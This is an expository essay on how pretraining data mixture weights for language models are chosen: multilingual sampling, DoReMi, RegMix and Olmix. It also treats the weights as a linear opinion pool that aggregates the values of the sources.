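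To cover four times as many languages without a higher loss on any of them, a developer would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less text per language. Training compute grows roughly with the product of model size and text, so it would rise 3.8-fold. Training four separate models, each covering a quarter of the languages, would take four times the original compute. By this estimate the benefits and drawbacks of sharing a model almost cancel out, and Longpre and colleagues call the curse mild. But their formula assumes equal weights and doesn't account for repetition, so it probably understates the difficulty of adding languages with very little text.

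Foroutan and colleagues varied the share of English in a mixture of 30 languages. When the total was fixed at 100 billion training tokens, the loss on the other languages stayed about level until English reached 40%, then rose. When they instead kept 90 billion tokens of the other languages and added English on top, the loss barely changed even with 60% English. English text therefore does harm mainly when it displaces other text, so a developer with a fixed budget still has to choose between languages.

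They then held English at 40 billion of 100 billion tokens, divided the rest among 25 to 400 other languages, and trained models with 3 billion parameters. The table shows how well the models did in English.

| Number of other languages | Loss, proportional | Loss, τ = 3.3 | Benchmark score, proportional | Benchmark score, τ = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 | 50.1 | 43.2 |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 | 49.3 | 43.8 |
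| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 | 49.6 | 42.1 |

With proportional sampling, adding languages had no visible effect on English, and the loss on the other languages stayed stable too. With temperature sampling, the loss on the languages already in the mixture rose by up to about 0.1 as the number of languages grew from 25 to 400. Foroutan and colleagues conclude that the problem comes from the limited capacity of models and from mixtures that give too much weight to noisy text in low-resource languages, rather than from the number of languages.

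The result for proportional sampling is less reassuring than it looks, because Foroutan and colleagues added languages in order of volume. The last 200 must have added very little text, and a mixture that hardly changes should produce much the same model. The gap of about seven points in the English benchmark scores is also hard to interpret. Foroutan and colleagues suggest that English benefits from related languages such as German and French, which get more weight under proportional sampling. But the gap already exists with 25 languages, where the two models predict English equally well.

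Some of the noise comes from text in the wrong language. Chung and colleagues cite an audit in which only 40% of the documents labelled as Marathi in mC4 were well-formed Marathi. Half were in other languages, and the rest were not language at all. A developer who upsamples the documents labelled as Marathi therefore mostly upsamples text that is not well-formed Marathi. When Chung and colleagues raised the confidence threshold for language identification, they lost 6% of all documents but 86% of those labelled as Welsh.

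### Gamayun's decision not to upsample

The Gamayun developers tried both methods and rejected them after comparing the perplexity of models trained on about 50 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

| Language | Proportional | τ = 1.43 | τ = 3.33 | UniMax, up to 6 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.37 | 7.47 | 8.42 | 8.68 |
| Russian | 5.68 | 5.86 | 6.01 | 6.14 |
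| French | 6.52 | 6.63 | 6.78 | 7.05 |
| German | 7.77 | 7.82 | 8.34 | 8.72 |
| Arabic | 6.17 | 6.05 | 5.88 | 6.15 |
| Bulgarian | 6.59 | 6.30 | 5.92 | 6.68 |
| Smallest language | 3.86 | 3.55 | 3.22 | 3.87 |

Higher temperatures helped the three languages with less text and hurt the four with more. The Gamayun Team kept proportional sampling because it was "more concerned with the high-resource languages". The choice of method depends on how much the developer cares about each language. If all seven count equally, the average loss is lowest at τ = 1.43, and even τ = 3.33 does very slightly better than proportional sampling.

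UniMax did worse than proportional sampling in six of the seven languages, which contradicts the results of Chung and colleagues. The difference may come from the data. Wikipedia is small, so a run of 50 billion tokens repeats much of it under any sampling rule, whereas Chung and colleagues had a web collection large enough to avoid repetition.

The final Gamayun model's language mixture also departed from web proportions. Its developers picked the twelve languages based on business priorities and available data, which gave every other language a weight of zero. They also started with about 37% English and later raised it to about 70%, the reverse of mmBERT's move towards equal weights. Their model caught up on English benchmarks with one trained on more than 70% English throughout, and stayed ahead of it on multilingual benchmarks.

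### Which languages help each other

How much a lower weight harms performance in a language also depends on how much that language gains from the rest of the mixture. Longpre and colleagues estimated this gain for pairs of languages by measuring how much longer a model takes to reach a given loss on one language when half its text is in another. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, ahead of French with 16 and Spanish with 13. Languages that share a script helped each other more than those that do not. The benefit was often one-sided, and across all pairs, how much one language helped another did not predict how much it was helped in return.

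Foroutan and colleagues found that a related language does not always help other languages more than English does. They trained models on Slavic languages, and separately on languages in Cyrillic script, with either English or Russian as the dominant language. English and Russian worked equally well when either made up no more than about half of the mixture. Above that share, when the other languages had little text of their own, Russian was slightly better. Combining English and Russian worked best. A model can therefore still perform well in a language with a low weight if the heavily weighted languages resemble it, which is more likely for Slovak than for Yoruba.

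### Languages as the unit

Developers say they use these methods to make models competent in each language. Google DeepMind added multilingual text to Gemma 3 "to improve language coverage". Marone and colleagues wanted their model to learn from low-resource languages "in the most impactful way". Lee and colleagues used a temperature "to boost the representation of low-resource languages", where "representation" means a share of the training text. They all judge the results by tests such as classification, question answering and translation. These tests don't measure whether more text in a language also brings its speakers' values into the model.

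These methods treat each language as a unit because they aim for competence in every language, which is a reasonable goal. An average score over nine languages counts Swahili as much as English, regardless of how many people speak each. UniMax applies the same principle to the weights, and Chung and colleagues call more uniform weights more equitable because they come closer to giving every language the same priority.

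Weighting languages equally is very different from weighting speakers equally. The next table shows the text shares and weights that Chung and colleagues calculated for their updated version of mC4. The last column is a rough estimate based on commonly cited numbers of native speakers and a world population of about 8 billion.

| Language | Share of text | Weight at τ = 3.33 | Weight under UniMax | Native speakers as a share of world population |
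|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 47% | 5.8% | 3.2% | 5% |
| Chinese | 1.9% | 2.2% | 3.2% | 12% (Mandarin) |
| Greek | 0.58% | 1.5% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| Hindi | 0.26% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 4% |
| Estonian | 0.15% | 1.0% | 0.91% | 0.01% |
| Bengali | 0.12% | 0.95% | 0.72% | 3% |
| Yoruba | 0.001% | 0.24% | 0.01% | 0.6% |

English's share of the collected text is about nine times its share of native speakers, and sampling at a temperature of 3.33 makes the two shares nearly equal. (Native speakers are an imperfect measure, because many more people use English as a second language.) Hindi, Bengali and Yoruba also move closer to their shares of native speakers but remain well below them. Greek and Estonian, which were already overrepresented relative to their numbers of speakers, become more so.

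No temperature can make the weights match the number of speakers, because the formula uses only text volume and never changes the order of the languages. The collection has slightly more Estonian than Bengali, so Estonian gets the higher weight at every temperature, even though Bengali has about 200 times as many native speakers. UniMax can give two languages equal weight, but it cannot reverse their order either. Both methods therefore give Estonian far more weight per speaker than Bengali.

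Chung and colleagues measured the mismatch for all of mT5's languages by dividing each language's weight by its share of the world's native speakers. Excluding Latin and Esperanto, which have few or no native speakers, the ratios ranged from one seventh to more than 900. European languages tended to have higher ratios. The five lowest were for Chinese, Punjabi, Yoruba, Bengali and Hindi, each of which has at least 50 million native speakers. mT5 did not include Odia, which has 33 million.

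The weights also depend on what counts as one language. If a developer splits a language's data in half and treats the halves as separate languages, their combined weight before renormalisation rises by a factor of $2^{1-1/\tau}$, or about 1.6 at τ = 3.33. Under proportional sampling, the split would not change their combined weight. The updated mC4, for example, has separate entries for Hindi, Hindi written in Latin letters, and Urdu, although Hindi and Urdu are largely mutually intelligible in speech. It has only one entry for Arabic, whose spoken varieties differ widely.

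Chung and colleagues themselves question whether the language is the right unit. They suggest exploring a method that counts every speaker equally, and hope for methods that consider both languages and speakers. Some languages have too little text for counting speakers equally. In a trillion-token run, giving Yoruba a weight equal to its 0.6% share of the world's native speakers would take roughly a hundred passes over the Yoruba text in their collection.

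## Weights found by algorithm and the goals they are given

Temperature sampling and UniMax set the weights by a formula before any training starts. Other methods search for the weights that produce the best model, usually by experimenting on small models. The developer has to define "best" for the search.

### The two-level problem

In their survey of data mixing, Chen and colleagues describe the search as one problem nested inside another. If θ stands for a model's parameters, $\ell$ for its loss on a text $x$, and $M$ for a measure on which lower is better, the two problems are

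$$\theta(w) = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_w}\left[\ell(x;\theta)\right], \qquad w^{*} = \arg\min_{w}\ M\left(\theta(w)\right)$$

The inner problem, on the left, is ordinary training on text drawn with the weights $w$. The outer problem is to choose the weights that produce the model that does best on $M$. The survey takes $M$ to be the loss on held-out text, which the model did not train on, but the formula works with any number a developer can calculate from a trained model.

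Training a full-size model for every candidate set of weights would be too expensive, so developers experiment on smaller proxy models. Some methods train a single proxy and adjust the weights as it learns. Others train many proxies, each on a different fixed mixture, and fit a formula that predicts how any other mixture would perform.

### DoReMi and the worst-served domain

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, introduced a method of the first type, and later papers routinely compare their own methods with it. They tested it mainly on the Pile, a public collection of 22 domains that include medical papers, court opinions, patents, computer code and a set of Common Crawl pages called Pile-CC. The method has four steps:

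1. Train a small reference model with some default weights. Its loss on each domain shows what a model of that size can achieve there.
2. Train a proxy model of the same size. At each step, calculate its excess loss on every domain, which is its own loss minus the reference model's. (Tokens that the proxy predicts better than the reference model count as zero.)
3. Raise the weights of the domains with the highest excess loss, and use the new weights for the proxy's next update.
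4. Average the weights over the whole run, and train the large model on text sampled with those averages.

Steps 2 and 3 approximately solve a minimax problem, which means making the worst case as good as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{w}\ \sum_i w_i\left[L_i(\theta) - L_i^{\text{ref}}\right]$$

A weighted average is highest when all the weight is on its largest term, so the maximum over $w$ equals the excess loss of the worst-served domain. In practice the weights move towards that domain gradually. If $\lambda_i$ is the current excess loss on domain $i$ and there are $k$ domains, each step changes the weight to

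$$w_i \leftarrow (1-c)\,\frac{w_i\,e^{\lambda_i}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{\lambda_j}} + \frac{c}{k}$$

with $c$ = 0.001, which keeps every weight above zero. Suppose two domains have equal weights and excess losses of 0.5 and 0.1. After one step their weights are about 60% and 40%, and after another step with the same losses they would be 69% and 31%. The extra weight makes the proxy learn the first domain faster, which reduces its excess loss and slows the shift.

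DoReMi uses a reference model because some text is inherently hard to predict. A model's loss on lists of random numbers stays high however many it sees, so weighting domains by raw loss would put too much weight on noise. When Xie and colleagues tried using raw loss with a 280-million-parameter model, the average loss rose to 2.62, compared with 2.32 for the Pile's default weights and 2.13 for DoReMi.

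DoReMi's main experiment used 280-million-parameter models to find weights for training an 8-billion-parameter model. The search took 8% as much computation as training the large model. Compared with the default weights, DoReMi's weights raised the average score on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks from 20.0 to 26.6. The model matched the final accuracy of the model trained on the default weights after 75,000 of 200,000 training steps. Its loss was lower on all 22 domains, and the highest loss on any domain fell from 1.71 to 1.46.

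This is surprising, since 13 of the 22 domains had lost weight. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples of very predictable text and gains little from more examples of nearly random text. Weight can then shift from both kinds to text of medium difficulty, where the model learns things that help on other text.

The next table shows some of the weights, including those from a second search with larger proxies.

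| Domain in the Pile | Default weight | DoReMi, 280-million-parameter proxy | DoReMi, 1-billion-parameter proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (Common Crawl pages) | 11.2% | 60.6% | 12.0% |
| OpenWebText2 (pages linked on Reddit) | 12.5% | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Books3 | 6.8% | 2.2% | 7.4% |
| PubMed abstracts | 8.5% | 1.1% | 14.6% |
| ArXiv papers | 10.5% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
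| GitHub code | 4.3% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Court opinions | 3.9% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% | 1.6% |

The two searches used the same objective and data but gave most of the weight to different web collections, and their weights for medical abstracts differed thirteenfold. When Xie and colleagues trained the large model on each mixture, both still beat the default weights on every domain. The smaller proxy's weights scored higher on the tasks, at 26.6 compared with 22.4. Xie and colleagues suspect that the search can settle on several different sets of weights, and that their optimiser works less well on larger proxies.

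### The fairness origin of minimax weighting

Minimax objectives guard against a mismatch between training and use. A model's average loss on any mixture of topics cannot exceed its loss on the worst topic, so reducing that loss limits how badly the model can do on whatever mixture its users bring. In 2019 Oren, Sagawa, Hashimoto and Liang applied this idea, called distributionally robust optimisation, to language models. In 2020 Sagawa and others published Group DRO, a version for known groups, whose update rule DoReMi uses. The earlier methods were meant to produce a robust model, whereas DoReMi discards the proxy model and keeps only the mixture weights.

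The idea also has a history in fairness research. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), Hashimoto and colleagues considered systems such as speech recognisers, which can have low average error but work badly for non-native speakers. They used a worst-case objective to limit the model's loss on minority groups, and linked it to John Rawls's theory of justice, which judges social arrangements by how the worst-off fare. Percy Liang co-authored all these papers, including *DoReMi*.

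DoReMi uses the same objective but applies it to text domains instead of groups of people. A domain in the Pile is a source of text, and its writers may have little in common. Pile-CC contains the writing of retired farmers, teenagers and marketing departments, but DoReMi uses only the average loss on all of it. If the model predicts one group's writing badly, that group gets no extra weight unless the whole domain has a high excess loss. Court opinions, by contrast, get their own weight because the Pile includes them as a separate dataset.

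Redrawing the domains around groups of people would remove this problem but leave another. Excess loss is relative to the reference model, which has its own training mixture. If that mixture contains little Yoruba, the reference model will predict Yoruba badly. A proxy that predicts it equally badly has an excess loss of zero, so the algorithm would treat Yoruba as well served. On another dataset, Xie and colleagues repeated the search, using the new weights to train the next reference model. This would not necessarily fix the problem, because a domain that looks well served in the first round can lose weight before the second. Xie and colleagues say that this kind of training might be good for fairness, but that the question needs more research.

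A low loss on a group's writing means only that the model predicts that writing well. A model can predict a group's opinions accurately and still express different ones when a user asks for the model's own opinions.

### Predicting the result from the weights

In *REGMIX*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) treated the search as a regression problem. They drew 512 random mixtures of the 17 Pile domains that had no copyright problems, and trained a model with 1 million parameters on a billion tokens from each mixture. They fitted a predictor built from decision trees to estimate the loss from the mixture weights. It can estimate the loss for a million new mixtures in less than ten seconds on an ordinary processor. They averaged the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted loss and trained a model with 1 billion parameters on the result.

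They first had to decide which loss to predict. None of their small models beat the Pile's default weights on every domain at once, so instead of predicting the loss on all the domains, they looked for a single domain whose loss tracked performance on benchmarks. They chose Pile-CC, whose loss had the strongest correlation with most of the benchmarks. They had expected Wikipedia to have it, since several benchmarks use its text. Liu and colleagues think Pile-CC correlated better because web pages cover so many topics.

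Their failure to improve every domain seems to contradict the DoReMi result. Model size may be part of the explanation, since a model with a million parameters has little room to learn everything. But DoReMi did not always improve every domain either. When Xie and colleagues used proxies as large as the final model, the loss improved on all 22 domains at 280 million parameters, but on only 15, 17 and 19 domains at 510 million, 760 million and 1 billion. This matters for the choice of objective because everyone can agree to adopt a mixture that is better for every domain, but once no such mixture remains, a developer has to decide which domains' losses matter more.

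On 13 benchmarks, the model trained with RegMix's weights averaged 48.6, the same as the one trained with DoReMi's weights and two points above the one trained with the default weights. RegMix's search used a tenth of the computation that DoReMi's did. Liu and colleagues had to rescale DoReMi's weights from 22 domains to 17, which may have put DoReMi at a disadvantage. However, a model trained only on Pile-CC, which requires no search, scored 48.5.

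Decision trees can fit almost any pattern, but they need many examples. A simpler approach is to assume a formula for the loss. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes an early one, the data mixing law of Ye and colleagues, which predicts the loss on one domain or task from the weights of all the training domains:

$$L(w) = c + a\,\exp\left(\sum_j t_j w_j\right)$$

Here $c$ is the loss that no change of mixture can remove, and $a$ scales the rest. Each $t_j$ measures how domain $j$ affects the loss, and is negative for domains that lower it. Suppose mathematical text has $t$ = −2 for a mathematics test and every other domain has $t$ = 0. Raising its weight from 10% to 20% multiplies the removable part of the loss by $e^{-0.2}$, or 0.82. The next ten points remove 18% of what is left, so the benefit shrinks as the weight grows. The formula leaves out model size and the length of the training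 run. Ye and colleagues added these through separate scaling formulas, and according to the survey the errors build up.

### Olmix and the benchmark objective

Olmix, the method used to set Olmo 3's mixture weights, also uses the mixing law, but it optimizes for benchmark performance. To design it, Chen and colleagues divided a web collection into 24 topics and tested models trained on mixtures of them on 52 tasks in mathematics, programming and question answering. They measured how many bits per byte a model needs to encode the correct answer, which is low if the model assigns that answer a high probability. This measure can detect small improvements in weak models that a score for right and wrong answers would miss.

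The procedure starts with at least three proxy models per domain, each with 30 million parameters. A separate mixing law for each task worked better than a single law for the average. A solver then finds the weights with the lowest predicted average over the tasks. No domain may repeat more than four times, and a penalty discourages weights that are far from proportional. Removing the penalty improved predicted performance but worsened actual performance, because the solver chose weights whose performance was overestimated.

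Both restrictions make the resulting weights depend on how much text a developer has collected. When Chen and colleagues relaxed the limit on repetition, the weight of software development rose and that of literature fell. They infer that literature had received its earlier weight mainly because more useful topics had run out of text.

They then simulated a real project in which developers add, revise and split datasets until there are 64 domains. For each mixture, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. Recalculating all the weights after every change improved the average by 12.2% over proportional sampling and used 832 proxies. A second method, which kept the ratios among most of the unchanged domains, improved the average by 12.0% and used 272 proxies. The best mixture from the second method needed about a third as many training steps as proportional sampling to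 reach the same performance.

These gains are for a limit on repetition suited to a trillion-token run. With the limit for 6 trillion tokens, about the length of Olmo 3's main run, the gain from recalculating everything was 7%. The table shows the best mixtures from both versions under the trillion-token limit, which helps to explain the drop.

| Domain | Proportional | All weights recalculated | Most ratios reused |
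|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical web pages | 0.5% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Python code | 0.3% | 7.2% | 5.3% |
| Web pages on science, mathematics and technology | 6.8% | 7.7% | 8.9% |
| Web pages on health | 6.3% | 7.1% | 5.0% |
| Web pages on politics | 9.8% | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Web pages on religion | 4.4% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Web pages on social life | 3.5% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| PDFs on politics | 0.6% | 0.2% | 3.9% |

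The 13.6% weight for mathematical pages is exactly what four passes over the collection supply in a trillion-token run, so the solver would probably have assigned a higher weight if it could. In a run six times as long, four passes would supply 2.3% of the tokens.

Both versions cut web pages about politics, religion and social life by about half or more. The World Values Survey questions people on all three subjects. Text about politics gets less weight because it does little to improve performance on the 52 tasks, not because Chen and colleagues set out to remove opinions.

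### Disputes over proxies

All these methods assume that a mixture that is good for a small model is also good for a large one. For RegMix, Liu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.97 between the losses they predicted from million-parameter proxy models and the actual losses of models a thousand times larger. The Olmix team trained proxies and larger models on the same mixtures and found a correlation of only 0.73 at a million parameters, but about 0.9 from 15 million upwards. Much of the disagreement may come from how each team counts parameters. RegMix's count leaves out the parameters that represent the vocabulary, and the Olmix team reports that RegMix's published "1M" model is closer to their own 15-million-parameter one. The teams also used different measures, since RegMix predicted the loss on web pages and Olmix looked at the average over many tasks.

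The amount of training data can be a bigger problem than model size. According to the survey, code and mathematics speed up learning when data is limited but add less as the run gets longer, so short trials tend to give them too much weight. *Repetition Mismatch* found a similar problem with small sources that repeat only in the full-length run. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* reports cases where the ranking of domains reversed when the data grew tenfold.

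That paper's own method, ByDoRe, returns to adjusting the weights while a single proxy trains. DoReMi's weights swing widely from step to step because each small batch of text gives a noisy estimate of the loss. To smooth out this noise, ByDoRe learns a probability distribution over possible weights and updates it to reduce the loss on Pile-CC. Its search used less than 1% of RegMix's computation. Models with 1 billion parameters, trained on 150 billion tokens, then averaged 48.5 with ByDoRe's weights, 48.2 with RegMix's and 47.9 with DoReMi's. These differences are too small to establish a winner, since Liu and colleagues found that repeated runs with the same weights varied by about 0.3. In a second test, which used only GitHub code and Enron emails, RegMix averaged 33.2, well below the 37.7 for hand-chosen weights, and ByDoRe averaged 38.4.

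Other work tries to improve the formulas. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, showed that several existing methods amount to minimising average loss under different assumed mixing laws, and that these methods estimate the laws' parameters inaccurately. Their method keeps re-estimating the parameters during training. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) adds model size to the formula and reports higher benchmark accuracy with less computation, in tests on models with up to 55 billion parameters, of which 1.2 billion are active at a time. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) presents a law whose mixtures gave lower perplexity than those from RegMix and the earlier exponential law. All of these methods are better ways of reaching a goal the developer has already chosen.

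### The choice of objective

The survey describes two more methods, with different goals. DoGE raises the weight of domains whose training updates also reduce the loss on a target domain that the developer picks. UtiliMax treats domains like investments in a portfolio and balances their usefulness against risk. A companion method, MEDU, uses an existing language model to estimate that usefulness, so the weights depend partly on that model's estimates.

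| Method | What it tries to minimise | What counts, and how much |
|---|---|---|
| DoReMi | Excess loss on the worst-served domain | Whichever domain is furthest behind |
| DoGE | Loss on a target domain | Only the domain the developer picks |
| RegMix and ByDoRe | Loss on Pile-CC | Web pages, in the proportions in which Pile-CC contains them |
| *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* | Average loss over domains | Usually every domain equally |
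| Olmix | Average error on 52 tasks | Every task equally |

Weighting tasks equally still requires someone to decide what counts as one task. Olmix counts the same set of short programming problems as a separate task in each of 17 languages, but combines the 13 humanities subjects in MMLU into a single task. Writing short programs in Haskell therefore counts as much as history, law and philosophy together. That may suit a developer who wants a good coding model, but it is a decision about what matters, which the experiments could not make.

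A small example shows how much the weights depend on the objective. Suppose a collection has two domains, A and B, and a developer knows exactly how the loss on each depends on the weights. The removable loss is $e^{-3w_A}$ on A, which the model learns quickly, and $e^{-w_B}$ on B, which it learns slowly.

| Objective | Weight of A | Weight of B | Removable loss on A | Removable loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
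| Lowest average loss | 52% | 48% | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Lowest worst-case loss | 25% | 75% | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Lowest loss on A alone | 100% | 0% | 0.05 | 1.00 |

All three answers are correct for their objectives. More accurate predictions would not help the developer choose among them, because the developer already knows everything about the effects of the weights. The developer still has to decide whether to favour the total, the worst-off domain or one particular domain, and minimax is only one of several rules for combining competing interests. If A and B are the writings of two groups of people, this decision is a value judgement in the ordinary sense.

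Different objectives sometimes produce similar weights. On the dataset behind Google's GLaM model, Xie and colleagues ran DoReMi repeatedly and got weights close to those that other researchers had tuned on benchmarks. Conversations, for example, got 22% with DoReMi and 27% with benchmark tuning, and news got 2% with both. The resulting models performed about equally well. That dataset has only a few broad domains, which may have left less room for the weights to differ.

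None of the objectives described here measures a model's values. The closest measures are a few question sets among the benchmarks. Social IQa, which both RegMix and Olmix use for testing, covers people's motives and reactions in everyday situations. MMLU's humanities questions include some on ethics, with one set about whether an action is clearly wrong by ordinary American standards. Each question has one correct answer, so a model scores well by matching the answer key, however much opinion varies in any population. The ethics questions are also a small part of one of 52 tasks. In the RegMix study, Social IQa scores barely differed between mixtures, ranging from 32.4 to 33.9 across 64 models trained with very different mixture weights. Guessing would give about the same score, since each question has three options.

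The method does not rule out such a measure. $M$ could be the distance between a model's survey answers and a population's, as long as proxy models can answer survey questions meaningfully.

Adding a second goal might not reduce capability much either. The two Olmix mixtures differ threefold in their weight for web pages on politics, yet the corresponding versions of the method improved the benchmark average by 12.2% and 12.0%. In the ByDoRe comparison, Wikipedia's weight was 2% with RegMix, 7% with DoReMi and 31% with ByDoRe, but the average scores were within 0.6 points of each other. Many mixtures seem to score about the same on benchmarks, at least for models with 1 billion parameters, so a developer could choose among them on other grounds.

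## What the weights aggregate

To choose among equally capable mixtures with people's values in mind, a developer needs to know how the weights affect a model's answers. One view is that the weights are an aggregation rule that turns many people's writing into one set of answers, somewhat as a voting system turns ballots into a result. For an idealised model, a few lines of algebra show which rule it is. Real models follow that rule only roughly, and there are reasons to doubt that text is the right kind of input for such a rule.

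### The linear opinion pool

Suppose three climate experts give the same rise in temperature probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and their panel has to report one number. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, use this example to introduce the problem of combining several people's probabilities. The best-known solution is the linear opinion pool, which goes back at least to Stone's *The Opinion Pool* (1961). If $P_i$ is person $i$'s probability function, the pool gives an event $E$ the probability

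$$P(E) = \sum_i w_i P_i(E)$$

with fixed weights that are never negative and sum to one. Equal weights give the panel 0.5, and weights of 60, 20 and 20% give 0.42. A weight of one for a single expert makes that expert a dictator.

This is the formula for the training distribution $P_w$, with sources in place of experts and texts in place of events.

As Dietrich and List explain, Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that only linear pools meet two requirements when there are more than two possible states of the world. The collective probability of an event must depend only on the individual probabilities of that event, and the group must adopt any opinion that all its members share. A person's weight must therefore be the same for every event, so an expert on sea ice cannot have extra weight on questions about sea ice. Similarly, a single weight for Wikipedia covers its articles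 on football and on abortion. Developers can get around this by dividing a source into topics and weighting each one separately, as the Olmo 3 team did with its web pages.

Dietrich and List argue that linear pooling can be justified procedurally but not epistemically. It can represent individual opinions fairly, but it does not make the best use of people's information, even when more competent people get more weight. If several experts each arrive at a probability of 0.9 from separate evidence, their combined evidence supports a probability above 0.9, but the linear pool stays at 0.9. Developers who upsample "high-quality" sources are therefore choosing weights for competence within a rule whose best defence is fairness. The rule follows from the training loss, so developers did not choose it on its merits.

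### Why an ideal model predicts the pool

Treat the training texts as passages of equal length, and let $q(x)$ be the probability that a model gives to a passage $x$. The model's average loss on the mixture splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_w}\left[-\log q(x)\right] = H(P_w) + D_{\text{KL}}(P_w \,\|\, q)$$

The first part is the entropy of the mixture, which measures how unpredictable the text is and does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if $q$ equals $P_w$ and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when

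$$q(x) = P_w(x) = \sum_i w_i P_i(x)$$

An ideal model gives each passage the average of that passage's probabilities in the sources, weighted by the mixture weights. This average is called a linear pool.

Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) give a general version of this derivation in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. Their version assumes that the model is flexible enough to represent the mixture and that training continues until the loss can fall no further. Neither assumption is strictly true of a language model, but the researchers expect models to approach the ideal as they improve.

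### How a prompt changes the balance

People rarely ask a model for a passage from nowhere. They supply a prompt $x$, and the model continues it with some text $y$. Dividing the probability of the two together by the probability of the prompt gives

$$P_w(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, p_i(x)\, p_i(y \mid x)}{\sum_j w_j\, p_j(x)}$$

where $p_i(x)$ is the probability of the prompt in source $i$, and $p_i(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the source continues it with $y$. Each source now counts in proportion to $w_i\,p_i(x)$. This is Bayes' rule, with the mixture weights as the prior and the prompt as the evidence. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) used the same idea to explain how language models pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt.

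Suppose the answer to some question is "yes" with probability 0.8 in source A and 0.2 in source B. The table shows how likely an ideal model is to answer "yes" under two sets of weights.

| Prompt | Weights 90/10 | Weights 50/50 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely in A and B | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 3 times likelier in B | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 20 times likelier in B | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
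| 1,000 times likelier in B | 0.205 | 0.201 | 0.005 |

Multiplying each weight by the relative probability of the prompt gives 0.9 for A and 0.1 × 20 = 2 for B. Source A then has 0.9/2.9, or 31%, of the influence, so the result is 0.31 × 0.8 + 0.69 × 0.2 ≈ 0.39.

The weights matter most when the prompt leaves the source unclear. The difference peaks when the prompt is three times as likely in B as in A, because a mild hint towards B cancels part of A's advantage under the 90/10 weights. A strong hint makes the weights almost irrelevant, and weak hints compound quickly. If each token of a 100-token prompt is 7% more likely in B than in A, the whole prompt is nearly 900 times as likely in B. The weights therefore have little effect in a long conversation full of personal detail, but a large effect on the answer to a short, neutrally worded question, such as a typical survey question.

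Adding more Yoruba text to the mixture would not make an ideal model express more Yoruba opinion in English. Yoruba text almost never contains an English question, so it would not affect the model's answers to English questions. Similarly, a Yoruba prompt is so much more likely to appear in Yoruba text than in English text that the balance between the two would not affect the model's answer. Real models carry over some of what they learn from one language to another, so experiments are needed to determine how far this holds for them.

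Dietrich and List also discuss external Bayesianity, the requirement that a group reach the same result whether its members take in new information before or after pooling. The linear pool does not meet this requirement. With 90/10 weights and the prompt that is 20 times more likely in B, updating each source before pooling gives 0.74, while pooling first gives 0.39. Dietrich and List worry that someone who controls when the group learns something could use such a gap to manipulate the result. With a language model, the developer always pools first and the user supplies the information afterwards, so the user's wording can shift the balance between sources.

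### A lottery between sources

A model with a pooled probability of 0.50 answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, rather than giving a moderate answer. In a longer text, the first words it generates become part of the prompt and shift what follows towards one source. Suppose A and B also answer a second, unrelated question "yes" with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. With equal weights, a model that has just answered "yes" to the first question answers "yes" to the second with probability 0.68. The two answers are correlated in the mixture even though they are independent within each source.

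Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models*, observed this lottery in a fine-tuning experiment. They trained models on puzzle solutions, half using one search strategy and half another, without labelling the strategies. Given enough data, models with 4 to 14 billion parameters used each strategy about half the time and almost never switched mid-solution. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, moderately favoured one strategy.

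The rule for choosing the output can change this. If a developer makes the model always give its most probable answer, a pooled probability of 0.74 for "yes" produces "yes" every time, and the lottery becomes something closer to majority voting. The source with the smaller weight then has no visible effect on that answer.

### How closely trained models follow the formula

The main technical objection is that real models generalise from their training text and do not merely average it. The averaging account does well in small, artificial settings, however. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) reports that transformers trained on mixtures of numerical tasks made nearly the same predictions as the exact Bayesian formula. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) varied the weights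 of two kinds of mathematical function in the training data, then had the model infer an unseen function from examples in the prompt. The weights had only a small effect on the model's errors, and this effect faded as the prompt gained examples, just as a prior matters less as evidence accumulates.

The account fails for inputs unlike the training data. Yadlowsky and colleagues trained a model on straight lines and sine waves, then gave it examples from a sum of the two. It predicted well when one component dominated, but erratically when both contributed a lot. A moral or political view that combines two familiar outlooks might lead to similarly erratic predictions, although large language models have seen far more varied combinations than this model.

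*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether models favour one side of a contradiction. In the main experiment, each mathematical problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only averaged would divide its probability equally between correct and wrong answers. An 86-million-parameter model gave the correct answer 49% of its probability when the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, and 59% when the errors were random. For models with up to 3 billion parameters, the figures were about 50% with consistent errors and 55 to 57% with random ones.

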